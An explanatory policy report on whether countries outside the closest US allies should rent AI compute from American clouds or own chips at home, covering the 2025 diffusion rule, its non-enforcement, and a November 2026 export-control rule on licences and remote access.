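# Renting AI compute from US clouds or owning it at home

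## What are the ways to rent or own AI compute?

AI compute is the processing power used to build and run AI systems. Organisations can rent it from a cloud company or buy and run their own machines. For countries that are not among the closest US allies, this choice is legal as well as commercial, because American companies design most of the chips and run the largest clouds. The US diffusion rule of January 2025 would have made it easier for these countries to rent from an American cloud than to buy chips, but the government never enforced it and has since rescinded it. A US rule of November 2026 again favours American buyers in five countries.

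### From chip to cloud service

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes an imaginary software developer in São Paulo who is building an app to help small farmers identify crop diseases from photos. She writes the code on a laptop, but the app runs on servers she rents from a large cloud provider. When a farmer sends a photo of a sick maize plant to an app like hers, undersea cables may carry it to a data centre in another country.

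AI chips are processors that do very many calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, from the American company Nvidia. The compute chapter of the World Bank's 2025 report *Strengthening AI Foundations* puts Nvidia's share of the data-centre GPU market at 92 percent in 2023. One chip is rarely enough for serious work, so engineers join many of them with very fast links into a cluster that works as a single machine.

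A data centre is the building that houses the cluster and provides its electricity, cooling and security. *Risks and Opportunities in Data Center and AI Investment in Emerging Markets* (Aykut, Jung and colleagues, 2026) explains that AI chips draw much more power per rack than ordinary servers and give off more heat, so a country can have plenty of data centres but few that could take a large AI cluster.

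A cloud service sells time on AI chips over the internet, and customers pay for what they use. Companies that do this from very large data centres in many countries are called hyperscalers, and the main ones are Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. They sell from cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres that each serve one area. Hyperscalers often lease space for their own machines from colocation firms such as Equinix and Digital Realty, which acquire the land, secure the power permits and build the data halls.

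A data centre's owner, operator (the company that runs the site or sells the cloud service in it), funder and hardware supplier can all be different parties. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists these roles separately for 775 data-centre projects outside the United States. In 537 of the projects, a foreign government or company filled at least one role.

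The compute a country needs also depends on whether it wants to train a model or run one. Training builds the model by processing huge data sets and repeatedly correcting the model's internal numbers. Inference uses the finished model to answer a question or produce an image. According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), training a model with 100 billion parameters or more can take tens of thousands of GPUs working in parallel, while inference needs far fewer chips working in step and skips the memory-intensive step of calculating corrections. A single answer takes little compute, but billions of answers a day take a lot, and Aykut and colleagues note that inference can end up using more energy than training did.

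They see little opportunity for most emerging economies in large-scale training, which tends to concentrate in a few places with massive, steady power supplies, and they name inference as the main source of data-centre demand in Asia and Latin America. Adapting an existing model, for example to a local language, falls between the two because it requires some training, but far less than starting from scratch. Governments may use the term "sovereign AI" both for training a frontier model and for having their hospitals use an existing one, but the two goals have different requirements.

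### Five arrangements

*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes national control over compute as a range from "managed interdependence" with foreign providers to full domestic control. The five arrangements below cover most of that range, roughly in order of increasing domestic control.

| Arrangement | Owner of the building | Owner of the chips | Who runs the service | Who can switch it off |
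|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renting in a foreign cloud region | Hyperscaler or colocation firm abroad | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler, its home government, the government where the region stands |
| Renting in a hyperscaler's region inside the country | Hyperscaler or colocation firm | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler | Hyperscaler, its home government, the domestic government |
| Renting from a domestic cloud company that owns US chips | The cloud company or its landlord | The cloud company | The cloud company | The cloud company, its landlord, the domestic government |
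| Privately owned cluster in rented space | Colocation firm | The domestic firm that uses them | The same firm, perhaps with a contractor | The firm, its landlord, the domestic government |
| State-owned national cluster | The state or a public body | The state or a public body | A public body or a contractor | The state, and the contractor if there is one |

"Switch off" here means stopping chips that are already running. Blocking future sales is a separate power, which the US government has over Nvidia's chips in all five cases.

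In the first arrangement, the customer's own government has almost no power over the supplier. It can regulate or block its citizens' use of the service, but the building and the company are both outside its jurisdiction.

When a US company runs a cloud region inside another country, both governments have authority over it. Aykut and colleagues list several examples, including Amazon's region in Malaysia, a $6.2 billion commitment running to 2038. Malaysia has authority over the region under the territorial principle, which lets a state regulate what happens on its soil. The United States has authority over Amazon under the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own companies wherever they work. Richardson and colleagues add that a claim of jurisdiction does not guarantee control. A government's ability to compel access or restrict use depends on its power to enforce, existing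 agreements between states and how far the company cooperates.

A domestic cloud company replaces the American operator but still uses American chips. The $4.3 billion computing centre that the Malaysian utility group YTL planned with Nvidia roughly fits this category. Renting and owning can overlap here. A start-up in Kuala Lumpur that buys chip-hours from a Malaysian company is renting, but the chips are domestically owned because the company that owns them has its headquarters in Malaysia. However, a local company that resells a hyperscaler's service under its own brand owns no chips, so its customers belong in one of the first two rows.

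The fourth arrangement suits a bank or an AI developer that wants exclusive use of its chips but doesn't want to construct a building. It buys the servers and places them in a colocation hall, where the landlord controls the power supply and physical access. The customer has to schedule jobs, arrange backups and replace hardware as it ages. Equinix and Digital Realty are both American, so renting space from either gives a foreign company control over power and access. A domestic cloud company in its own building doesn't have this exposure, so the order in the table is only rough here.

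In Richardson and colleagues' data, nearly all supercomputer projects were public or public-private, while ordinary data centres were mostly private. A state that owns a machine outright may still not fully control it. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) separates legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction, compliance and formal ownership, from operational sovereignty, the practical ability to keep compute, networks and energy running. A ministry that owns a cluster but depends on a foreign vendor's engineers to run it has legal sovereignty but only part of operational sovereignty.

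Estonia's "data embassy" fits none of the rows. Since 2017 Estonia has kept this backup of its digital services and critical data in a Luxembourg data centre. Estonia owns the hardware, and an agreement between the two countries gives the facility the same rights as a conventional embassy. Although it is not an AI cluster, it shows that a state can own machines abroad, just as a foreign company can own machines in that state's territory.

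### Why compute crosses borders, and what gets in the way

People can use chips in another country by moving only data, which makes compute unusually easy to trade. The World Bank calls it the most traded input to AI at present, ahead of connectivity, local data and skills. *The Economics of Cloud Infrastructure*, by Charlita De Freitas, Kerf and colleagues, models cloud computing as a commodity, a standardized service that countries trade much as they trade goods. On this view, a data centre goes wherever the total cost is lowest. *Data as a Commodity*, a short companion article from the World Bank, includes in that cost energy, digital infrastructure, skilled staff, compliance with local data rules, and a premium for risks such as political instability or unreliable power.

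AI compute is not quite a commodity, because the newest chips are not available everywhere. *WANSpec* (Martin and Dogar, 2026) reports that Amazon offered its AI model service in 30 regions but ran Claude Opus 4.1, one of the larger models on it, in only three. A customer with a cloud region in the same city may still have to send demanding work abroad.

Using a distant data centre adds delay. *Solving AI Foundational Model Latency with Telco Infrastructure* (2025) puts a typical round trip between a user and a cloud data centre at 50 to 150 milliseconds, and at more than 200 between continents. That delay matters for live speech recognition or controlling a robot, but hardly matters for summarizing a meeting or reviewing a stack of documents overnight. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026) notes that delay also depends on routing, congestion and the layout of submarine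 cables, so distance alone is a poor guide to it.

Queues can matter more than any of these. Martin and Dogar sent very short prompts from seven Amazon regions to a small Claude model running in six regions, forty times every 15 minutes for three days, and timed the wait for the first piece of the answer. They ran the test in August 2025 and again in January 2026. The typical wait was shortest when the request stayed close to home. But for requests from London, northern Virginia and Oregon, the wait that only one request in twenty exceeded was shortest when the request went to a different continent. Martin and Dogar attribute this to queues for busy chips. They could observe Amazon's system only from outside, but connection times stayed steady, which makes a network fault unlikely. For most text-based uses, speed alone is therefore a weak reason to insist on chips at home. However, the three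 regions are all in rich countries with excellent links, and users with poorer links may fare worse.

Bandwidth is the harder limit in poor countries. Internet speeds are below 25 megabits per second in low-income and lower-middle-income countries and above 300 in high-income ones, according to the World Bank. A 5-gigabyte fixed broadband plan costs 29 percent of the average monthly income in low-income countries. More and more undersea cables reach Africa, but much of their capacity goes unused because too few lines carry the data inland. A farmer with a bad connection cannot reach a national cluster either, which weakens bandwidth as an argument against renting from abroad.

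Laws can also limit renting compute from abroad. Some countries require certain data to stay within their borders (data localization), which can rule out using a foreign cloud region for that data, even if the connection is good. A cloud company's home country can restrict whom the company may serve.

### Who sells, who buys and who hosts

Using company annual reports for 2016 to 2021, the World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87 percent of the world's cloud computing exports. The American share held steady over those years, while China's rose from 1 to 6 percent and Germany's fell from 10 to 6, leaving about 1 percent for all other countries. The estimate is several years old, but a country that rents compute from abroad is probably still renting it from an American company.

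The buyers are mostly rich countries, and so are the hosts:

| Country income group | Share of US cloud exports, 2023 | Share of world colocation capacity, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 84% | 77% |
| Upper-middle | 14% | 18% |
| Lower-middle | 2% | 5% |
| Low | 0% | Under 0.1% |

Brazil and Mexico account for a third of US cloud exports to developing countries. The export column uses World Trade Organization statistics, which put total US cloud exports at $8.3 billion in 2023, only 4 percent of the revenue of the three biggest providers. The World Bank warns that the true figure could be far higher, partly because sales between multinationals' subsidiaries and data centres in different countries may not be recorded as trade. Small flows between pairs of countries also go unreported, so the zero for low-income countries represents a very small amount rather than none.

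The capacity column measures colocation space in megawatts. It leaves out data centres that companies or governments build for their own use, and it covers ordinary servers as well as AI chips. The upper-middle-income figure includes China. Without China, low- and middle-income countries have 65 percent of the world's people but 16 percent of colocation capacity. The gap is wider for supercomputers. High-income countries have 97 percent of the computing capacity on the TOP500 list of the fastest machines, although the list probably understates China's capacity. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) summarizes a census of public cloud regions, which found that most advanced AI chip capacity is also in a small number of countries.

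Demand has spread much further than the hardware. In mid-2025 more than 40 percent of ChatGPT's traffic came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam, according to the factsheet for the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025). Those users are already relying on somebody's data centre, in many cases a foreign one. A government that wonders whether to change this has five tests to apply to each arrangement:

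1. Legal control: which governments and courts can give orders to the operator, and can those orders reach the data as well as the chips?
2. Data law: where a country restricts the movement of data, do its rules demand a data centre on its soil, a domestic owner, or neither?
3. Cost and pricing: what does an hour of useful work cost once idle chips enter the bill, and how far can a supplier raise its prices before customers leave?
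4. Continuity: who could cut off the service or the supply of chips, how quickly, and what would go on running?
5. Skills: do local engineers learn more from operating a cluster than from building on a rented one?

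## How did the 2025 diffusion rule favour US-run data centres?

The diffusion rule limited the number of AI chips that most countries could import, but relaxed the limits for companies that passed a US security review. A large American cloud company could get a single approval covering most of the world, while a Malaysian or Brazilian company needed a separate approval for each country, on stricter terms. Owning chips at home stayed legal but was harder than renting them from a US cloud.

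In its last week, the Biden administration issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and administers export controls. The rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply.

### Three tiers of countries

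Lawyers and analysts describe the rule in terms of three tiers. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's summary, lists them:

- **Tier 1:** the United States and 18 close allies. Twelve are in Europe (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), and the others are Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
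- **Tier 3:** Macau and 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- **Tier 2:** everyone else. India, Brazil, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia were all in this group, but so were Israel, Switzerland, Poland and Portugal.

BIS's criteria for Tier 1 were that a country's government had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and that local firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based in Tier 1 could buy chips for use there without a licence once they had signed a certification. The existing near-ban continued for Tier 3.

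The rule measured computing power in total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is working on. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 TPP. The controls began at 4,800 TPP, or lower for chips that packed a lot of performance into a small area. A newer chip with twice the H100's TPP would have counted twice as much towards any limit, so the chip counts below are in H100 equivalents.

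### Four routes to chips in a Tier 2 country

| Route | Who could use it | Limit in one Tier 2 country | Counted against the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | Any buyer based outside Tier 3 | About 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer | No |
| Ordinary export licence | Buyers without validated status | About 50,000 H100s, shared, for 2025 to 2027 | Yes |
| National validated end user (NVEU) | Vetted companies based outside Tier 3 | 40,000 H100s for each company in early 2025, rising to 320,000 in 2027 | No |
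| Universal validated end user (UVEU) | Vetted companies based in Tier 1 | 7 percent of the company's own AI compute | No |

The small-order exception covered 26.9 million TPP per buyer per calendar year. The buyer had to certify it was within the limit, and the exporter had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment above about 200 H100s. Subsidiaries could not each claim the full amount, because BIS counted everything their ultimate parent company owned. The exception excluded sales through distributors. Because the limit reset each January, a ministry or university could have bought about 5,100 H100s between 2025 and 2027 without a licence. Many national research clusters would have fitted within that total.

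Larger orders needed an ordinary licence, which drew on the country's shared allocation of 790 million TPP. BIS would presume approval until the country reached that total and would refuse applications afterwards. Chips that had arrived before 2025, had broken or had left the country did not count towards the total. Every application needed a firm purchase order and most licences would expire after a year, so buyers would have struggled to reserve part of the allocation for a project still being planned. A government could double the allocation by giving the US government assurances about protecting the chips. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a fact sheet on the rule, adds that such governments would align their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States.

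American companies without validated status could also use up the shared allocation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a question-and-answer page, counts any chips approved under an ordinary licence against the host country's allocation and makes no exception for American buyers. These companies might have had an advantage over local competitors, because the rule set a presumption of approval for any company headquartered in Tier 1. The rule did not specify whether that presumption would still apply once the host country's allocation was full.

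### Validated end users

A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance, so exporters can ship to it without applying for a licence each time. BIS opened this programme to data centres in October 2024, and the diffusion rule split it into a universal and a national version.

A UVEU or its ultimate parent had to be headquartered in Tier 1. One authorization let it build data centres anywhere outside Tier 3, if it gave BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new site. An NVEU could come from any country outside Tier 3, including the United States, but it needed a separate authorization for each country where it wanted to install chips.

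The owner of the chips had to apply in both cases. Any other company that operated them needed validated status as well, so a local owner could not avoid the vetting by hiring Amazon or Microsoft to run its cluster.

Chips sent to either kind of validated company did not count against the country allocation, partly because they had their own limits. BIS also intended the country allocation to push companies towards vetting, and wrote that it would encourage them to qualify. In an example on its question-and-answer page, a company that becomes an NVEU stops applying for licences and moves from the shared allocation to one of its own.

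The NVEU limits rose every quarter until 2027:

| Period | Limit per company per country (million TPP) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first quarter | 633 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second quarter | 949.5 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third quarter | 1,266 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth quarter | 1,582.5 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first quarter | 1,899 | 120,000 |
| 2026, second quarter | 2,690.25 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third quarter | 3,481.5 | 220,000 |
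| 2026, fourth quarter | 4,272.75 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all year | 5,064 | 320,000 |

These figures cover everything installed by that date, not new purchases in each quarter. BIS set them about 12 months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced training to need. Several NVEUs could operate in the same country, each with its own full limit.

### A worked example

A UVEU had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI compute in Tier 1 countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single Tier 2 country. A UVEU headquartered in the United States also had to keep at least half of its AI compute there.

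An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of 2 million H100s would have to keep at least 1 million of them in the United States. It could put at most 500,000 in all Tier 2 countries combined, and at most 140,000 in any one of them. It could fill that limit in Malaysia, India and Brazil and still have 80,000 left for a fourth country. Once it reached the limit in Malaysia, it would have to add about 13 chips elsewhere for every further chip it installed there, so its growth in Malaysia would depend on how fast it was building in the rest of the world.

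All the unvetted buyers in Malaysia would share about 50,000 chips, a little over a third of the 140,000 that this one American company could install. A second American company of the same size could bring in another 140,000.

A Malaysian company with NVEU status would have started with a much lower limit than the American company but overtaken it within a year. Its limit would have been 60,000 H100s in the second quarter of 2025, when exporters had to begin complying, 170,000 a year later, and 320,000 in 2027. The American company's limit would have been 140,000, and it would have needed about 4.6 million H100s worldwide to place 320,000 in one country. The universal route would have helped a small American cloud even less. With 100,000 chips worldwide, it could have placed only 7,000 in Malaysia, so it would have done better to apply as an NVEU itself.

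For a company that could pass the vetting, the size limits favoured American ownership only briefly. The conditions attached to each kind of status influenced the choice more.

### What each company had to accept

Both kinds of validated company had to meet the same basic security standards. Data centres had to comply with FedRAMP High, a standard for cloud services that handle sensitive US government data, and an outside assessor had to confirm this every year. The server area could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to vet anyone with unescorted access, exclude people who had worked for the government or military of a Tier 3 country, and report on their chips twice a year. BIS gave them until January 2026 to meet the standards for data centres, AI cybersecurity and staff.

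Meeting the same standards can cost some applicants more than others. The large American clouds already sold services to US agencies under FedRAMP, while many Tier 2 companies would have had to start from nothing. Applicants also had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Tier 3 companies, which could have been expensive for a telecoms group with a lot of Huawei equipment.

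Other conditions differed openly:

- **Agreements between governments.** The guidelines made a Tier 2 company eligible for NVEU status only if its government had an arrangement with the United States. Another passage of the rule was softer and said only that Washington might seek assurances. If either government ended the arrangement, the NVEU could lose its status. A UVEU could lose the right to operate in that country too, but its status elsewhere would remain.
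- **Extra requirements.** BIS could add conditions for an NVEU depending on the risks in its location. For a UVEU, the rule ruled out extra conditions for the original approval, although BIS kept the right to impose them when the company entered a new country. BIS aimed to decide on complete UVEU applications within 30 days and gave no such target for NVEUs.
- **Customers and location.** An NVEU had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers when it applied, and an updated customer list every six months. It also had to explain how it would prove that its chips had stayed in the authorized country, for instance by timing signals to nearby secure servers.

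The rule's controls on model weights may have mattered more to a local cloud company than any of these. Weights are a trained model's internal numbers, and anyone with a copy can run the model. For the first time, BIS controlled the export of weights, though only for closed models (whose developers keep the weights private) trained with at least 10^26 operations. A validated company could store such weights in a Tier 2 country only at a facility that a Tier 1 company owned or operated.

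A Malaysian NVEU running its own data centre could therefore have owned 320,000 H100s and still been unable to host the most advanced American models. An American cloud region in the same city could have hosted them if it met the security standards. The Malaysian company's customers could still have used those models over the internet, which the rule did not newly restrict, but they would have been renting from another company.

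Both kinds of company needed permission from BIS to train a model above the threshold in a Tier 2 country or for a customer based in one. This restriction did not cover ordinary inference or a limited amount of further training on an existing model. The controls also exempted all open-weight models, and closed models no more capable than the best open one. An owner at home could therefore have built a substantial business on open models.

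### The case for steering countries to vetted clouds

BIS first pointed to the risk of diversion, citing reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. It was more worried about model weights, because a thief can copy them and send them anywhere instantly. On this argument, chips are safest with a company that BIS has inspected, and weights are safest with a company based in a country whose government the United States trusts.

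BIS also wanted American companies to stay ahead. It reasoned that they might need large clusters abroad, and might need to store models there to serve foreign customers well, so a total export ban would have held them back. The universal authorization let them expand abroad, while the placement limits stopped them from moving too much of their computing power out of the country. The White House described the aim of these limits as "keeping frontier training at home" and said it was essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

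The risk of diversion cannot explain all of the placement limits. BIS itself considered chips in Germany or Japan to pose little risk, yet an American UVEU could not put more than half of its compute outside the United States. That limit makes sense as industrial policy, or as a way to keep the largest training runs within reach of the US government.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a RAND paper, Heim (2025) describes the framework as using compute as a "strategic leverage point" over how AI spreads. AI developers depend on chips, so a government that controls chip exports can influence who builds what. Heim lists the position of Tier 1 compute providers among the framework's strategic implications. On this reading, the rule favoured vetted clouds by design.

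### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the trade body for American chip companies, thought the rule was much too broad and put licences and quotas on mainstream products whatever their use. SIA (2025) called it "uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise" and rejected BIS's claim that it addressed only the starkest risks at the frontier of AI.

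The rule did require the same kind of permission for a hospital's chips as for a frontier developer's. However, the small-order exception would have let the hospital buy 1,700 H100s a year with a signed certificate, and a separate exception covered chips that were not designed or marketed for data centres. The White House said that the overwhelming majority of orders fell under the small-order exception. But that is a share of orders, not of chips, and one order for 100,000 chips has as much computing power as a thousand orders for 100. The rule would have mainly affected the large orders, in which members of the Semiconductor Industry Association had sales at stake.

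In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Harithas (2025) doubts that cloud companies will guard AI chips well. They choose locations with cheap power, few infrastructure hurdles and generous incentives. The governments there may be unreliable partners for the United States, and China may have influence over them. Every new data centre abroad also gives someone another chance to divert chips.

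The rule addressed some of this. A UVEU had to notify BIS 60 days before moving chips between countries or building in a new one, and BIS could then require a licence or add conditions. The 7 percent limit kept any one company from concentrating its foreign chips in one risky country. But the limit was the same for every Tier 2 country, so a company could fill its quota in the cheapest location rather than the safest, and BIS would have had to use its discretion to prevent that.

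Harithas also suggests that Tier 2 countries might respond by working together on a "Third Way". They would build mid-level chips, data centres and models that were good enough to give them some independence, without trying to match the United States. If that happened, the rule would have driven away the customers it was meant to attract.

How likely this was depends on what else those countries could buy. Given Nvidia's dominance, most of them could not get large numbers of chips elsewhere in the short term. A country that wanted a modest cluster also had little reason to look for another supplier, because of the small-order exception and the 50,000 shared chips. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because BIS published no allocations beyond 2027 and said it would review later ones every year. A government planning a data centre to last a decade or more would have had good reason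 to look for a second supplier, even if its current allocation was generous.

*Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis by the research firm Rhodium Group, questions the assumptions behind US AI policy, including that Washington could control the spread of AI at all. One week after BIS released the rule, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Rhodium says dramatically lowered the barrier to AI diffusion. If developers can build strong models with less computing power, limits on chips give the United States less leverage.

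The controls on model weights would have loosened automatically as open models improved, because they exempted closed models no better than the best open one. But the chip limits would have stayed the same until BIS changed them. A country with a capable open model would still need computing power to run it for millions of people, and the rule would have limited how much of that power unvetted local companies could own.

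Some critics shared the rule's goal of having other countries rely on American technology but objected to its method. CNAS (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, argues for an American-led AI ecosystem but calls the restrictive approach "compute containment". It recommends combining American leadership in compute with "AI diplomacy". They and the rule's supporters disagreed about whether limiting chip sales would bring other countries to American clouds or send them looking for alternatives.

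### The decision not to enforce

The dispute was never settled, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply, that it would drop the rule. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its officials not to enforce the rule, said that a formal rescission would follow and promised a replacement. The rule remained formally in place pending rescission. The official record shows that the public had submitted 67 comments by the time of the announcement (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Companies had been able to apply for validated status since January, but the country allocations never limited any purchases.

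## Who needs a US licence to buy AI chips now?

As of December 2026, companies in most countries can buy advanced AI chips without a US licence. The main exceptions are buyers in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, in most Gulf states, in Vietnam and Central Asia, and in five countries that the US government added in November: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. In those five, local companies need a licence but American companies don't.

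The list of five countries comes from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It is an interim final rule, so it has been in force since 19 November even though the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also formally ended the diffusion rule and created a worldwide control on data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Following an executive order, its text calls AI "Super Intelligence", but this doesn't change which chips are meant.

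### What BIS removed and what it kept

BIS has removed the diffusion rule's worldwide licence requirement, so a company in India or Mexico no longer has to consider country allocations or validated status. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS also removed several licence exceptions and the control on model weights. A Malaysian company can therefore host even the most advanced closed American models if their developers agree to provide a copy.

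BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to chips made abroad with American technology. Without it, a server maker in Taiwan could ship Nvidia systems to Malaysia outside US jurisdiction. The controls also cover "transfers", meaning a change of user within one country. A Brazilian company that buys used AI servers from another Brazilian company may therefore need a US licence.

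### The country groups

BIS sorts countries into lettered groups, and one country can be in several. The November rule restores the licence requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which are set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*:

- **D:1, national security:** China, Russia, Vietnam, Cambodia, Laos, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan, Georgia, Armenia and others.
- **D:4, missile technology:** Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman, Egypt, Jordan, Pakistan and others, as well as China.
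- **D:5, US arms embargo:** China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela, Myanmar, Afghanistan and others.

The labels describe older worries than AI. Saudi Arabia needs a licence for AI chips because it is on a list about missiles.

Israel is also in D:4, but it may not need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) exempted any country that was also in A:5 or A:6, two groups of friendlier countries, and Israel is in A:6. The November rule restores the earlier requirements, so it probably restores that exemption too.

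The table shows how the rules treat an order for advanced data-centre chips, depending on where the chips are going and where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters.

| Destination | Local buyer | US-headquartered buyer | Chinese-headquartered buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| D:1, D:4 or D:5 country, such as Vietnam, Saudi Arabia or China | Licence | Licence | Licence |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil | Licence | No licence, but the seller must report | Licence |
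| United Arab Emirates | No licence if BIS has approved the company | No licence if BIS has approved the company | Licence |
| Most other countries, such as India, Mexico or Kenya | No licence | No licence | Licence |

The table leaves out the separate control on data centres with Chinese customers, which can apply in any row, and BIS's lists of companies that face their own restrictions.

A buyer who needs a licence may still get one. Even for China, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of applications for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips. For a buyer in Thailand or Saudi Arabia, the requirement may mostly mean delay, paperwork and doubt about the outcome.

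The requirement in the right-hand column of the table dates from November 2023, when BIS began to require licences for companies with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever they operated. The diffusion rule then moved part of this requirement to another section of the regulations, as STR Trade's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the diffusion rule, companies were unsure whether that part still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

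### How the Emirates got out

Until July 2026 the United Arab Emirates was in export control group D:4 with its neighbours. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) then moved it to A:5, a group made up mostly of close US allies. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) describes a new system in which BIS approves individual companies for advanced chips, so the change did not open the market to every Emirati buyer.

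Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the approved companies include the Emirati firms G42 and Core42 as well as Amazon and xAI. The Emirati government can also buy without a licence. Domestic ownership in the Emirates therefore has roughly the same legal standing as an American cloud, provided the owner is on the list.

Few countries could copy this. The Commerce Department justified the change by citing decades of cooperation against Iran, the Emirates' help during the US-Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Thailand or Brazil would have to offer something else. But the case shows that Washington will let local companies own large numbers of chips when it has other reasons to trust or reward their government.

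### The exclusion for American buyers

BIS added the five countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Secretary of Commerce can add more, in consultation with the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser, so companies in India or Mexico could later need a licence too.

The exclusion covers chips going to a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. The party that exports, reexports or transfers the chips is responsible for the reporting, according to Morrison Foerster. In a sale to Microsoft in Malaysia, that would usually be the chip or server supplier.

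Suppose a Thai cloud company orders 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, for a data centre in Thailand. The supplier has to find out who owns the company and who will use the chips, then apply to BIS for a licence. BIS can approve the sale, with or without conditions, or refuse it. If the company later wants to sell some of the chips to a Thai university, that sale also needs a licence.

Now suppose Amazon places the same order for the same district. The supplier confirms that Amazon is American, checks that the chips won't serve large Chinese customers, ships them without waiting for approval, and reports to BIS. Amazon could put the chips in a hall owned by a Thai landlord, because the exclusion depends on who receives or uses the chips, not who owns the building.

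The Thai company is worse off than it would have been under the diffusion rule, whose small-order exception would have covered all 1,000 chips. BIS appears to have removed that exception, so even a modest university cluster in the five countries now seems to need a licence. Amazon is better off because the new exclusion doesn't require a security review or cap the share of its compute that Amazon can put in Thailand.

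The licensing rules therefore favour American clouds more than before in five countries, and no longer favour them in most others. A Kenyan or Indian company can buy chips on the same legal terms as Amazon. A Saudi or Vietnamese company needs a licence, as does Amazon when it builds in those countries.

A company's nationality is only a partial guide to diversion risk. American companies are easier for BIS to investigate and punish than a newly formed data-centre company in Johor whose owners are hard to trace, because their executives, records and most of their assets are within reach of US courts. But the exclusion from the licence requirement doesn't cover Japanese or German companies, although BIS had put both countries in the diffusion rule's most trusted tier. Diversion risk alone cannot explain why a large Japanese telecoms group needs a licence in Thailand when a small American start-up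 doesn't. The rule gives American firms a commercial advantage, whether or not BIS intended one.

American ownership could become valuable for the same reason. A Thai data-centre company would gain the exclusion by selling itself to an American company, but not by taking on a minority American investor. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to joint arrangements. Morrison Foerster describe it as covering American "ultimate consignees or end users", which leaves room for argument about chips that a Thai company owns but an American company uses. Companies planning such a project have good reason to ask BIS before they order.

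### Renting to Chinese companies

Until November, a Chinese company could rent advanced chips in Malaysia even if it could not own them there. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Malaysian company could legally buy the chips, keep them in Malaysia and let engineers in Beijing train models on them.

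Anyone who ships or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that gives companies from D:5 countries or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s). BIS will judge applications case by case. It controls the chips and has not declared that renting out compute is an export.

The control applies in every country, even where the owner can buy chips freely. It also covers American clouds, because American buyers are exempt only from the licence requirement for the five countries. Amazon can bring chips into Thailand without a licence but would need one to use them to serve a large Chinese AI developer.

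Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together "linked" data centres, meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. Two sites without such links seem to have separate limits. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

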